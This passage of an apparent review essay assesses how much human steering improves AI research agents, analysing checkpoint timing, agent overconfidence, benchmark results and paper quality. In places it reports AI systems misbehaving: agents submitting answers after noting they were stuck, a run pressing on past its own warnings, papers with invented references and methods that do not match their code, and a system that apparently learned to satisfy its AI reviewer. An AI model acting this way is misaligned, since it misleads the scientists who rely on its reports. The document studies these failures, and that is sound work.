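| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, clarifying the goal helped greatly at 10% of the run and not at all by 70%. Gulati and colleagues advise agents to confirm the goal within their first few actions and to ask about inputs in the first half of the run. They also write that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this, since learning the goal at 90% of the run still raised success from 46% to 71%. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The office tasks, the third group, were so difficult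 that timing made no clear difference.

The results support confirming the objective before the main analysis begins, although none of these tasks was scientific research, where a wrong objective might waste days. BioAgents Deep Research limits its first cycle to the literature, which creates an opportunity to confirm the objective then.

### How reviews limit compounding errors

The probability of an error grows with the number of steps since the last review. If each step has a 1% chance of error, 100 unreviewed steps have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If a scientist instead reviews the work every 20 steps, each block of 20 has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% chance of containing an error. If the reviews catch and repair 80% of faulty blocks, 3.6% of blocks remain faulty, and the chance that at least one of the five blocks remains faulty is 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵, or about 17%. If the reviews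 catch and repair only 40%, that chance is 44%.

A selective gatekeeper saves time but lets some errors through without review, so the system can miss most faulty blocks even when the scientist reviews well. If the gatekeeper pauses for half of the faulty blocks and the scientist catches 80% of those, the system catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all faulty blocks.

Frequent reviews don't come out ahead in this calculation. A single review at step 100 that caught and repaired 80% of faulty runs would leave errors in only 13% of runs (0.634 × 0.2), fewer than the five reviews leave, because one successful review repairs the whole run, while each of five reviews can miss something. The case for frequent reviews is that they are easier to do well and waste less work. Few people can inspect 100 steps as thoroughly as 20, and the single review would have to catch about 73% of faulty runs to match the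 five reviews. An error at a random point also waits about 50 steps for a review at the end of the run, compared with about 10 when reviews come every 20 steps, and any work that depends on it may have to be redone.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally risky, and a repair removes every error in the block without adding any. Real errors often cause others, as the lost caveat did in the invented study of fat-burning genes, and a repair can miss some of the work that relied on the error. But automatic checks would catch some errors before the scientist saw them. The figures of 17% and 44% show how much the quality of review matters, but they don't predict any real system's error rate.

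### Do agents ask when they need help?

An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to estimate its chance of being wrong. If it puts its probability of success at *b*, then *p* = 1 − *b*, and it should ask when *b* < 1 − *k*/(*Lc*). For example, if catching a mistake would save four times the cost of a pause on average, the agent should ask whenever its estimate of success falls below 75%.

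This works only if the estimate is accurate, and agents are often overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that estimated 77% would carry on without asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses mathematical analysis and simulations to study a similar rule, in which a weaker model passes a task to a stronger one instead of a person. It also finds that success depends on calibration, which means that tasks given a 77% chance of success should succeed about 77% of the time.

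Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling agents to look for bugs. Agents also tended to predict success better before starting a task than when reviewing their finished work, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A gatekeeper might therefore do better if told to find a reason to stop than if told to decide whether to continue.

The most direct test of asking for help is a benchmark from April 2026. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in the instructions of each. Some gaps were missing facts, some were ambiguous requests, and others were contradictions. For instance, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could put questions to a simulated person, a language model that supplied the missing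 information only when a question addressed one of the gaps. An agent had to resolve every gap to complete the task. These are the results for the database tasks, with success again meaning at least one correct attempt in three:

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Share of gaps resolved by asking | Share of questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
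| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, all four models succeeded more than 67% of the time with full information, but none succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask for missing information. The models could do most of the tasks, but they didn't obtain the information they needed.

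The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures on the database tasks, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An uncertainty threshold could help with that kind of failure, because the software could force a pause when the model reports doubt, but it can't help when a model has no doubts to report.

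Many of the gaps became visible only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task and ask questions but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A single checkpoint at the start would miss most gaps of this kind. The advice to confirm goals early still holds, because a research project can have both an unclear objective and problems that appear only in the data.

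Models can also be trained to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In April, no model that had to ask scored above 40% for task success or above 58% on the combined measure of question quality. Scale Labs' public ranking now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models. Trinh, Luu and colleagues note in a later article that the original results all used one such program, and that developers have since released many others.

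Agents may also behave differently when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday scenarios involving files, calendars, messages and purchases. In one part, the models judged a proposed action, and in another they carried out the same task with tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests a gatekeeper on written cases may therefore overestimate how often it will pause in a real run.

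Explicit rules helped, and three of the models applied them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. This is a reason to give a gatekeeper written triggers instead of telling it to pause when unsure. But some of BioAgents' triggers still leave the difficult judgement to the model. For example, a gatekeeper told to pause for contradictions has to recognise that two findings contradict each other.

Evidence from real use is more encouraging but less precise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which resembles the forked-paths trigger. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions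 that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Needless questions

An agent can find more gaps by asking about everything, but answering its questions takes up the time it was supposed to save. Nearly two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions on the HiL-Bench database tasks were irrelevant, as were nearly three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's on the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps resolved into an *F*₁ score, which is low if either share is low. An agent that resolved four of five gaps but asked 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would score 14.5%.

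The same model can ask too little in some situations and too much in others. Pochampally compared the ten models' judgements with the majority view of three computer-science students. Depending on the model, they went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have gone ahead. The students often disagreed among themselves, so these figures measure agreement with them more than correctness. Still, making a model more cautious would probably mean that it wrongly goes ahead less often but stops unnecessarily more often.

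More questions don't guarantee better results either. Gulati and colleagues also ran three models on office tasks with missing information and let them choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and completed 3% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and completed 11%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The models also differ in ability, so the comparison can't show that asking less is better. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively, which is late for a question about the goal.

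Needless pauses do further harm if they teach people to approve without reading. One remedy is to make each pause hold up less work. BioAgents Deep Research already runs tasks in parallel, so a similar system could continue with tasks that don't depend on the scientist's answer. For example, it could search the literature on velorin's dose while waiting for an answer about why treated livers contain fewer immune cells.

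Making pauses less burdensome doesn't help with errors that no agent notices, but ordinary software can detect some of these. For example, it could detect the malfunction that gave all eight methods a bias of zero in AutoResearchClaw's unattended run. In a second run, a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and the new paper reported real differences. AutoResearchClaw's coding instructions already call for a small trial that warns when every condition scores the same. A rule in the orchestrator could force a pause whenever the final results are identical, even if no agent flags them.

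Errors that look normal need another kind of checkpoint, such as having a scientist occasionally review a randomly chosen step that the system was confident about. If three of 20 reviews found a serious mistake, the estimated rate of serious mistakes among confident steps would be 15%, with wide uncertainty. SmartPause could also use these reviews to adjust its threshold for pausing at stages where it no longer asks for human input.

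## Does human steering improve the research?

BioAgents Deep Research offers semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes in the same software, which would make it convenient for testing whether a scientist's involvement improves the work. Weidener and colleagues did not run that test, so the evidence has to come from other systems. Three groups of developers have compared steered and unsteered runs of Agent Laboratory (January 2025), AutoResearchClaw (May 2026) and DiscoveryAgent (November 2026). Steered runs did better each time, but the gain ranged from tiny to very large, and in each case something other than steering could account for part of it.

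### Agent Laboratory: better papers, frustrated users

Schmidgall and colleagues asked researchers to produce two papers each in Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode, which pauses after every subtask for their approval or notes. One paper was on a topic they chose and the other on a topic from a list of five. Outside reviewers gave the papers an average score of 4.38 on the ten-point scale used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ten doctoral students gave an average of 3.8 to papers the system wrote alone on the listed topics. Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 5.85, so co-piloting closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

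The autonomous papers came from three language models, whereas the co-piloted ones used o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, for everything except the literature review. The autonomous papers written by o1-mini also averaged 3.8, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gain. Reviewers also scored individual qualities out of 4. With researchers' notes, the co-piloted papers scored higher than the autonomous o1-mini papers on clarity (2.63 versus 2.1), presentation (2.88 versus 2.4) and technical quality (2.75 versus 2.3). Scores for significance (2.25 versus 2.2) and contribution (2.13 versus 2.2) were nearly the same.

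The sample was very small. The co-pilots' average ratings are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests four researchers and therefore eight papers. A gain of 0.58 would then be fewer than five points across all eight papers, which a few generous reviewers could account for. Half of the co-piloted papers were also on topics that no autonomous paper covered.

The co-pilots were less impressed than the outside reviewers. On a five-point scale, they gave the experiments in their papers 2.38, whereas the doctoral students had given 3.2 to the experiments in o1-mini's autonomous papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact plan. The two sets of ratings are compatible, because outside reviewers judge the paper as it stands, while co-pilots compare it with the paper they wanted. Steering the agents with notes improved the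 papers, but it didn't let the researchers get the studies they had in mind.

### AutoResearchClaw: seven schedules of advice

Liu and colleagues ran the whole AutoResearchClaw pipeline on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules for human input. The software inserted scripted expert advice and approvals at set stages, and no scientists took part. By design, every schedule that covered a stage received the same input there.

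A paper counts as accepted if it scores at least 5 out of 10. The published acceptance rates leave out runs that failed to produce a valid paper. The last column counts those runs as rejections, because a scientist gets nothing from them.

| Schedule | Stages with input | Valid papers | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of all 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
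| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed gates | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 selected stages | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

CoPilot still leads after the recount, but by a smaller margin. With ten topics per schedule, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) gives a p-value of about 0.07 for 7 acceptances against 2, and about 0.65 for 7 against 5. The acceptance counts alone therefore don't distinguish six pieces of advice from three gates or from approval at every stage.

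The quality scores separate the schedules better. Each schedule had only one run per topic, so luck affects the scores, and a second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. When they ran the system three times on each topic without human input and kept the best result, the average score was 5.62, compared with 4.03 for single runs. The best of three draws from a normal distribution averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation between runs on one topic would be about (5.62 − 4.03)/0.85 ≈ 1.9 points. The difference between two schedules with eight papers each would then have a standard error of 1.9 × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 0.95. CoPilot's lead of 3.24 over full autonomy is more than three times that. Its lead of 2.08 over Step-by-Step is a little over twice the corresponding error, and Gate-Only's lead of 1.00 over full autonomy could easily be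 luck. These are only estimates, since Liu and colleagues advise against comparing best-of-three scores with single runs, and the two averages cover different numbers of topics.

Running the system three times and keeping the best paper is also an alternative to steering it. At $3 to $15 a run, two extra attempts cost less than an hour of most scientists' time, and the ten best-of-three papers averaged 5.62, higher than under any schedule except CoPilot. However, only three of these ten papers scored 5 or more, compared with seven of CoPilot's ten.

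#### Why would approvals do harm?

The strangest result is that Step-by-Step scored two points lower than CoPilot. It covers all six of CoPilot's stages, so it should have received the same advice, plus approvals at the other 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without adding information, but it is hard to see how an approval that asks for no change could make a paper worse. Reviewer fatigue can't explain the drop either, because the reviewer was a script.

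The two schedules may not have received the same advice. The appendix describes Step-by-Step's input as mostly approvals and CoPilot's as full intervention, so the six important stages may have received less guidance under Step-by-Step than the design implies. The number of interventions is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text, but 6 and 23 in their results table. The appendix mentions additional "smart pauses" for CoPilot, which might explain why its count is higher in the text. They can't explain the same discrepancy for Step-by-Step, because it already covers every stage.

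The people approving each step evidently didn't read the papers. An audit of 20 papers from the Full-Auto and Step-by-Step schedules found the abstract in the wrong place in all 20 and a duplicated figure in 16. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that close supervision by a scientist harms research, though it does suggest that approval without substantive input has little value.

#### Early and late advice

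The Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment schedules each cover half of CoPilot's six stages. Pre-Experiment, which covers literature selection, hypotheses and experimental design, raised average quality by 0.25 over full autonomy. Post-Experiment, which covers the analysis of results, the draft and the final quality check, raised it by 1.05. If the two effects added up, CoPilot would have scored 5.33, almost two points less than it did.

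Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to each half fixing a problem that the other can't. On one topic, early advice cut a planned experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. But a paper can still overstate the results of a feasible experiment. Late advice can restrain those claims but can't supply measurements that the experiment failed to produce, and only six of the ten Post-Experiment runs yielded a valid paper. (The system doesn't draft a paper when it has no usable measurements, and 11 of the 13 failures across all schedules happened at that point.) The explanation makes sense, but by the same rough estimate of luck as before, the unexplained two points have a standard error of about 1.4, so the experiment doesn't establish that the halves reinforce each other.

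#### Who marked the papers?

It is unclear from the description of the seven-schedule experiment who or what judged the results. Liu and colleagues describe only one topic in detail, and both of its scores came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. That was one of the six stages at which CoPilot received input, so the advice could have influenced the scoring as well as the paper. Automated scores are also a doubtful measure of quality. When Schmidgall and colleagues had an automated reviewer and people score the same Agent Laboratory papers, the automated scores averaged 6.1 and the human scores averaged 3.8, and the automated scores did not predict the human ones.

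A stricter test of AutoResearchClaw found a much smaller benefit. On 25 topics, two AI graders independently scored the code, the execution and the analysis of results against topic-specific criteria, and penalised any number they could not trace to a recorded output. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and full autonomy 0.596, a gain of about 9%. Nearly four-fifths of the gain came from the analysis of results, and the code was almost equally good with and without advice. The second version of The AI Scientist, running on the same language model, scored 0.419, so the gap between it and unsteered AutoResearchClaw was more than three times the gain from advice. The graders scored experiments rather than finished papers, so the results exclude any effect of late advice on the draft. Even so, the 9% gain seems a more cautious guide to the value of steering than the jump from 4.03 to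 7.27.

### Topic T10: eight identical results

The topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, T10, is which version of cross-validation works best when data are scarce. Cross-validation is a way to choose between models by repeatedly holding back part of the data, training on the rest and testing on the part held back. The unattended run reported a bias of exactly zero for all eight versions. The system's own checks flagged that the conditions were identical and that nothing varied, but the run continued and produced a complete paper, which scored 4.0.

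The CoPilot version scored 8.0. The scripted advice was to confirm that the different versions gave different results, make sure the slowest one (which holds back a single data point at a time) would finish within the time limit, and claim only what the logs supported. In the new run, the system compared nine methods, found differences between them and presented its conclusions as exploratory.

A few sentences of human advice saved an experiment that would otherwise have produced no useful result, which shows how much steering can help. But little of the advice required an expert. Any statistician would question eight identical zeros, and a rule that halted the run when the software issued its warning might have had much the same effect.

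Some of the improvement in the steered run may also be due to a luckier debate. One debating agent in that run warned that the slowest method might exceed the time limit, and another asked whether the design could detect meaningful differences. In the unattended run, the agents let the hypotheses through without checking either point. The script also included a question about the exact fault that ruined the unattended run. If whoever wrote it already knew about that fault, the experiment overstates what a scientist could contribute during a live run, when nobody yet knows what will break.

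### DiscoveryAgent: a scientist on the protein task

Queen and colleagues ran DiscoveryAgent twice to predict the effects of mutations in proteins. In one run, the system chose its own hypotheses. In the other, a human machine-learning scientist with experience of protein modelling chose or edited the hypothesis between rounds. The data came from 217 assays (laboratory tests of many variants of a protein), with about 556,000 variants for training and 141,000 held back for the final evaluation.

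For each assay, Queen and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of the variants with the measured one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous run. The steered run did better on 134 of the 217 assays (62%).

The scientist's direction visibly changed the method. The autonomous run combined scores from existing protein models and learned how much weight to give each. The scientist steered the other run towards learning the effects of mutations directly from the measurements, using 98 features of the protein and the mutation. This approach can pick up interactions between features that a weighted combination of scores misses. The autonomous approach remained competitive for proteins with many known relatives, for which the existing models have more evolutionary evidence.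 The two runs ranked second and third among 113 methods, including 106 published reference predictors.

#### Why 217 assays are not 217 experiments

The difference between the runs is statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the test answers a narrower question than whether steering helps. Suppose a run's score on assay *a* is *m* + *r* + *e*ₐ. Here *m* is the average that its mode would achieve over many runs, *r* is the luck of this particular run, such as which ideas it happened to try first, and *e*ₐ is variation from one assay to another. Averaging over 217 assays makes the *e*ₐ terms nearly cancel, which leaves

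(*m*₁ − *m*₂) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The first bracket is the effect of steering, and the second is the difference in luck. More assays can't separate the two. Similarly, giving 217 exam questions to one pupil from each of two schools would show which pupil is better but little about which school is better. Queen and colleagues compared one run in each mode, so *r* is unknown. If *r* had a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference in luck would have a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, more than the average difference of 0.038 they measured across the assays.

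The runs also used different models to write code. The steered run used Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eight of its eleven rounds and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the rest, while the autonomous run used Sonnet throughout. On the same benchmark, an ordinary coding agent working in a loop achieved a median of 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is larger than the one between the steered and autonomous runs. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the result to steering alone because the runs differed in models and budgets. DiscoveryAgent ran its other prediction task, classifying stars, only in autonomous mode, so that task provides no comparison with a steered run.

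#### What the scientists corrected

DiscoveryAgent's three case studies, in astronomy, economics and immunology, included no unsteered runs for comparison, so they can't measure the benefit of steering. The scientists' accounts do describe what they spent their time correcting.

The economist was studying the cost of home insurance in Florida. Survey data can describe who pays how much, but the system kept attempting to infer causes, and the economist had to redirect it between rounds. The astronomer repeatedly had to settle whether the project's goal was to pick out nearby galaxies or to estimate each galaxy's distance precisely. A model that improves at the first doesn't necessarily improve at the second. The astronomer also decided when further searching was no longer worthwhile. The biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. Many of the system's hypotheses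 needed substantial editing to become biologically meaningful, and it tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise the significant results.

It is harder to tell who deserves credit for the ideas. Queen and colleagues asked Claude Code, a general coding agent, for 100 hypotheses about the same immune-cell data. Only one combined the two properties that define relay genes (responding to many genes and influencing many others), and later analysis didn't support a prediction it made. They take this as a sign that their process produces more distinctive hypotheses. But they compared a single request with 13 rounds of analysis, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the biologist from the effect of having studied the data. They report that DiscoveryAgent proposed the relay-gene hypothesis after the biologist had focused the project on autoimmune disease.

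### Reports from other projects

Cancer researchers had a similar experience with AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2 that looks for hypotheses whose test results are surprising. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes a collaboration with researchers at Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in which some of the system's hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their own knowledge, though Ai2 gives no figures for the improvement. A measure of surprise can't distinguish a discovery from an error in the data, or from a result that is surprising only because the system lacks background knowledge that every oncologist has.

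Zhu and Wang never ran HLER, their economics pipeline, without a researcher at its two gates, so they can't say what the researcher's decisions added. The improvements they measured came from software. Automated inspection of the dataset made more of the proposed questions answerable, and a reviewer agent that requested further analyses and revisions raised the papers' average score from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10, although the same language model wrote and scored the papers. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. Agent Laboratory's human co-pilots had much the same effect, so an automated critic might be able to supply part of what they added.

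Many people in the field already favor human steering. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, survey work up to June 2026 and judge collaboration under human control to be the most credible way to use these systems. Sun and colleagues designed AGON around the motto "machines scale, humans steer", with people choosing the questions and setting the standards that critic agents enforce. They base this approach on three months of use in more than ten scientific fields. Such experience helps reveal how systems fail, but measuring what a person adds also requires running the same projects without one.

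### When adding a person makes things worse

Research on human-AI collaboration in general gives a reason to doubt that more human involvement is always better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

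This can happen when a person can't tell which of an AI system's answers are wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, and the person overrules one answer in ten at random, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. The person helps only by overruling wrong answers more often than right ones. The pooled results fit this account, since combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also showed losses in tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

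Steering research involves both sorts of task. Approving a finished analysis is a decision, while rewriting a hypothesis or redesigning an experiment is closer to creation. AutoResearchClaw's results show a similar pattern, with content helping more than approval, but its approvals came from a script that exercised no judgement. The pooled experiments are also only loosely comparable to work with research agents, because they appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before any of the systems discussed here existed, and redirecting a project that lasts several hours is a different job from accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

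Vaccaro and her co-authors also use a stricter test than the developers of research systems do, checking whether a person and a machine together outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. The evaluations of Agent Laboratory, AutoResearchClaw and DiscoveryAgent only compare steered systems with unsteered ones, and none includes a scientist working without the system. For many users the weaker test is the relevant one, because they would not have had time to do the study by hand. But a steered system could pass it and still produce worse research than the scientist would have done alone.

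### What kind of help, and when?

The findings are most consistent with each other if steering means giving the system something it lacks. "Use 60 combinations instead of 240", "check that the methods give different results" and "learn from the measurements directly" each changed what the system did next. Approval alone changes nothing unless the human would otherwise have rejected the work. This would explain why AutoResearchClaw gained more from six pieces of advice than from input at all 23 stages, though chance or the script, whose content is uncertain, could also explain it.

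The evidence favours human steering at the experimental design and the interpretation of results. Advice on the design has to come before the experiment runs, and advice on the claims can come only afterwards, so a single checkpoint can't cover both. There is much less evidence that steering helps with the choice of hypothesis, which Queen and colleagues consider the most important stage. Early advice in AutoResearchClaw, including advice on the hypotheses, added only 0.25 points by itself. Co-pilots who could influence every stage of Agent Laboratory did not raise the papers' significance or contribution. In the protein task, having a scientist choose the hypotheses raised the median correlation by at most 0.02.

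That doesn't refute Queen and colleagues, because choosing a good question could do little to improve the results of these tests. The topic or prediction target was usually fixed in advance, and an automated judge that checks whether claims match the logs doesn't score whether the question was worth asking. In the open-ended case studies, where the choice of question mattered more, the scientists report spending much of their effort on it. The opinion that steering matters most at the level of ideas is therefore based on the scientists' accounts and on earlier studies of AI-generated ideas.

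Nearly all of the steering came from people with relevant training or from a script meant to imitate them, and nobody compared experts with novices. The economist had to know what survey data can support, and the cancer researchers needed clinical experience to make their corrections, but the request that rescued T10 required only suspicion of eight identical results. It might work well to have software handle checks like that one and specialists handle the rest.

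A better experiment would run the same questions several times in each mode, using the same models and budgets. Live scientists would do the steering and record their hours, and human reviewers would score the papers without knowing which were steered. A third group of runs would receive extra computation or automated criticism instead of human advice, since both have raised scores without anyone steering. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on a ten-point scale, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9² ≈ 57 runs in each mode, or somewhat fewer if both modes cover the same topics. At AutoResearchClaw's prices, the computing for 114 runs would cost less than $2,000. The scientists' time would be the larger expense, because at six interventions per run they would have to step in more than 340 times.

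## How far can a fully autonomous run be trusted?

Steering improved the results in every comparison so far, but sometimes by very little. DiscoveryAgent's unattended run on the protein task already ranked third among 113 methods. If unattended runs always did that well, most scientists' time would be better spent on other work than on waiting for checkpoints.

### What unattended runs have produced

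Kosmos processes far more material in one run of up to 12 hours than a person could. Mitchener and colleagues asked the academic groups they worked with how long it would have taken them to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run. The seven answers averaged 6.1 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months.

They also estimated the time from the amount of work, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for a data analysis and 174 working hours in a month. With the average of 1,500 papers and 166 analyses per run, this gives

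(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

More than half of those hours go on reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. The groups' estimate avoids this problem because it starts from the findings, but it is still a guess about work that nobody did. The groups also judged 20 cycles to be equal to only about twice as much of their working time as the first five, so by that measure the last 15 cycles together added about as much as the first five.

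The findings are better evidence than the time estimates. Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, each corroborated by a specialist's separate analysis. Three match results that scientists had already obtained but Kosmos did not consult, and four are new. In the study of cooled mice, nine of the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15, and its estimates of how much the molecules changed were almost identical to the researchers' (R² = 0.998). One of the new findings is statistical evidence that high blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The team chose these seven to demonstrate what Kosmos can do, so they don't show how often a run produces something comparable.

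Prediction tasks allow a fairer comparison, because every system's model is tested on the same held-out data. In the star-classification task, Queen and colleagues asked each system for a program that sorts stars into seven types. They scored the programs by balanced accuracy, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent, with no scientist | 86.23% |
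| Kosmos | 85.12% |
| Coding agent working in a loop | 84.05% |
| Model using features designed by experts | 83.56% |
| AutoDiscovery | 83.09% |
| Coding agent given one prompt | 80.91% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 63.43% |

DiscoveryAgent needed only four rounds and 38 queries. Its classifier used 46 features of the light, compared with 138 in the experts' model, and beat that model by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.005). Its lead over Kosmos was not significant (p = 0.19). The table compares one classifier from each system, so another set of runs might rank the top few differently. The AI Scientist did badly because it did not use the data it was given, and often built its methods on synthetic data instead. Anyone watching the run would have noticed this early.

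### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make the boldest case for full autonomy. They describe a Google system whose agents take a problem from a published machine-learning paper, look for weaknesses in its method, test improvements and write a new paper. A run takes about two and a half days and costs about $3,800. The system beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems, by 25.2% on average. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of that average.

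AI reviewers graded most of this work. One, ScholarPeer, also criticised drafts during writing, and the system ran extra experiments to answer its criticisms. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, saw only the finished papers. The table shows the share of papers each reviewer would accept, for problems taken from spotlight papers at the ICML conference.

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
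|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| ScientistTwo, after one round of review | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| The human-written spotlight papers | 79.7% | 96.9% |

The first round of review raised the acceptance rates of both reviewers. The second raised only ScholarPeer's, while the number of papers accepted by the Stanford tool fell from 36 to 34 of 49. ScholarPeer also accepted a larger share of the AI papers than of the human-written spotlights, whereas the Stanford tool accepted a far smaller share. This is what one would expect if the system had partly learned to satisfy ScholarPeer instead of doing better research. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system, argues that developers must validate a reviewer before they interpret any improvement that the reviewer both guides and scores.

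AI reviewers also don't always agree with one another. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026), three language models graded 75 AI-written papers, and GPT-5.4's scores showed only weak agreement (a correlation of about 0.32).

The most useful evidence on ScientistTwo's papers is a comparison by nine experienced reviewers, who rated 33 of them against accepted human papers on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The AI papers averaged 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of benchmarks and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. Nam and colleagues also checked the papers against the underlying code. Before any correction, the code reproduced every reported score, but 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. After they added agents to find and fix these faults, the 49 remaining papers passed every check. Automatic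 checks seem to work well on faults like these, where the paper can be compared directly with the code.

### How accurate is a Kosmos report?

Mitchener and colleagues drew 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. The percentages for each type of statement fit the counts in the table, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts.

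| Type of statement | Accurate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

The sample is large enough to show that errors were common in these three reports. It can't give a reliable error rate for Kosmos in general, because three reports cover few kinds of data and statements from the same report can share a mistake. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the intervals. The figures date from November 2025, and a system built on newer models might do better.

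A "refuted" verdict doesn't always mean that Kosmos was wrong, since two competent analysts can make different choices and get different numbers. A "supported" finding can also be wrong. In the invented experiment where treated and untreated mice were sampled at different times of day, a second analyst with the same data would confirm the difference in the fat-burning genes, even though the time of day could have caused it.

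The drop at interpretation is probably real. If each statement were independent, a gap this large between interpretations and all other statements would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Errors in the premises may explain part of the drop. An interpretation that depends on two data results and one claim from the literature can be right for the right reasons only if all three are correct, which would happen 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 ≈ 60% of the time. In that case, Kosmos would be reasoning soundly from incorrect premises, and more accurate analyses would fix most of the problem. If it instead draws bad conclusions from correct results, better analyses would help much less. We can't tell from the published percentages which explanation is right.

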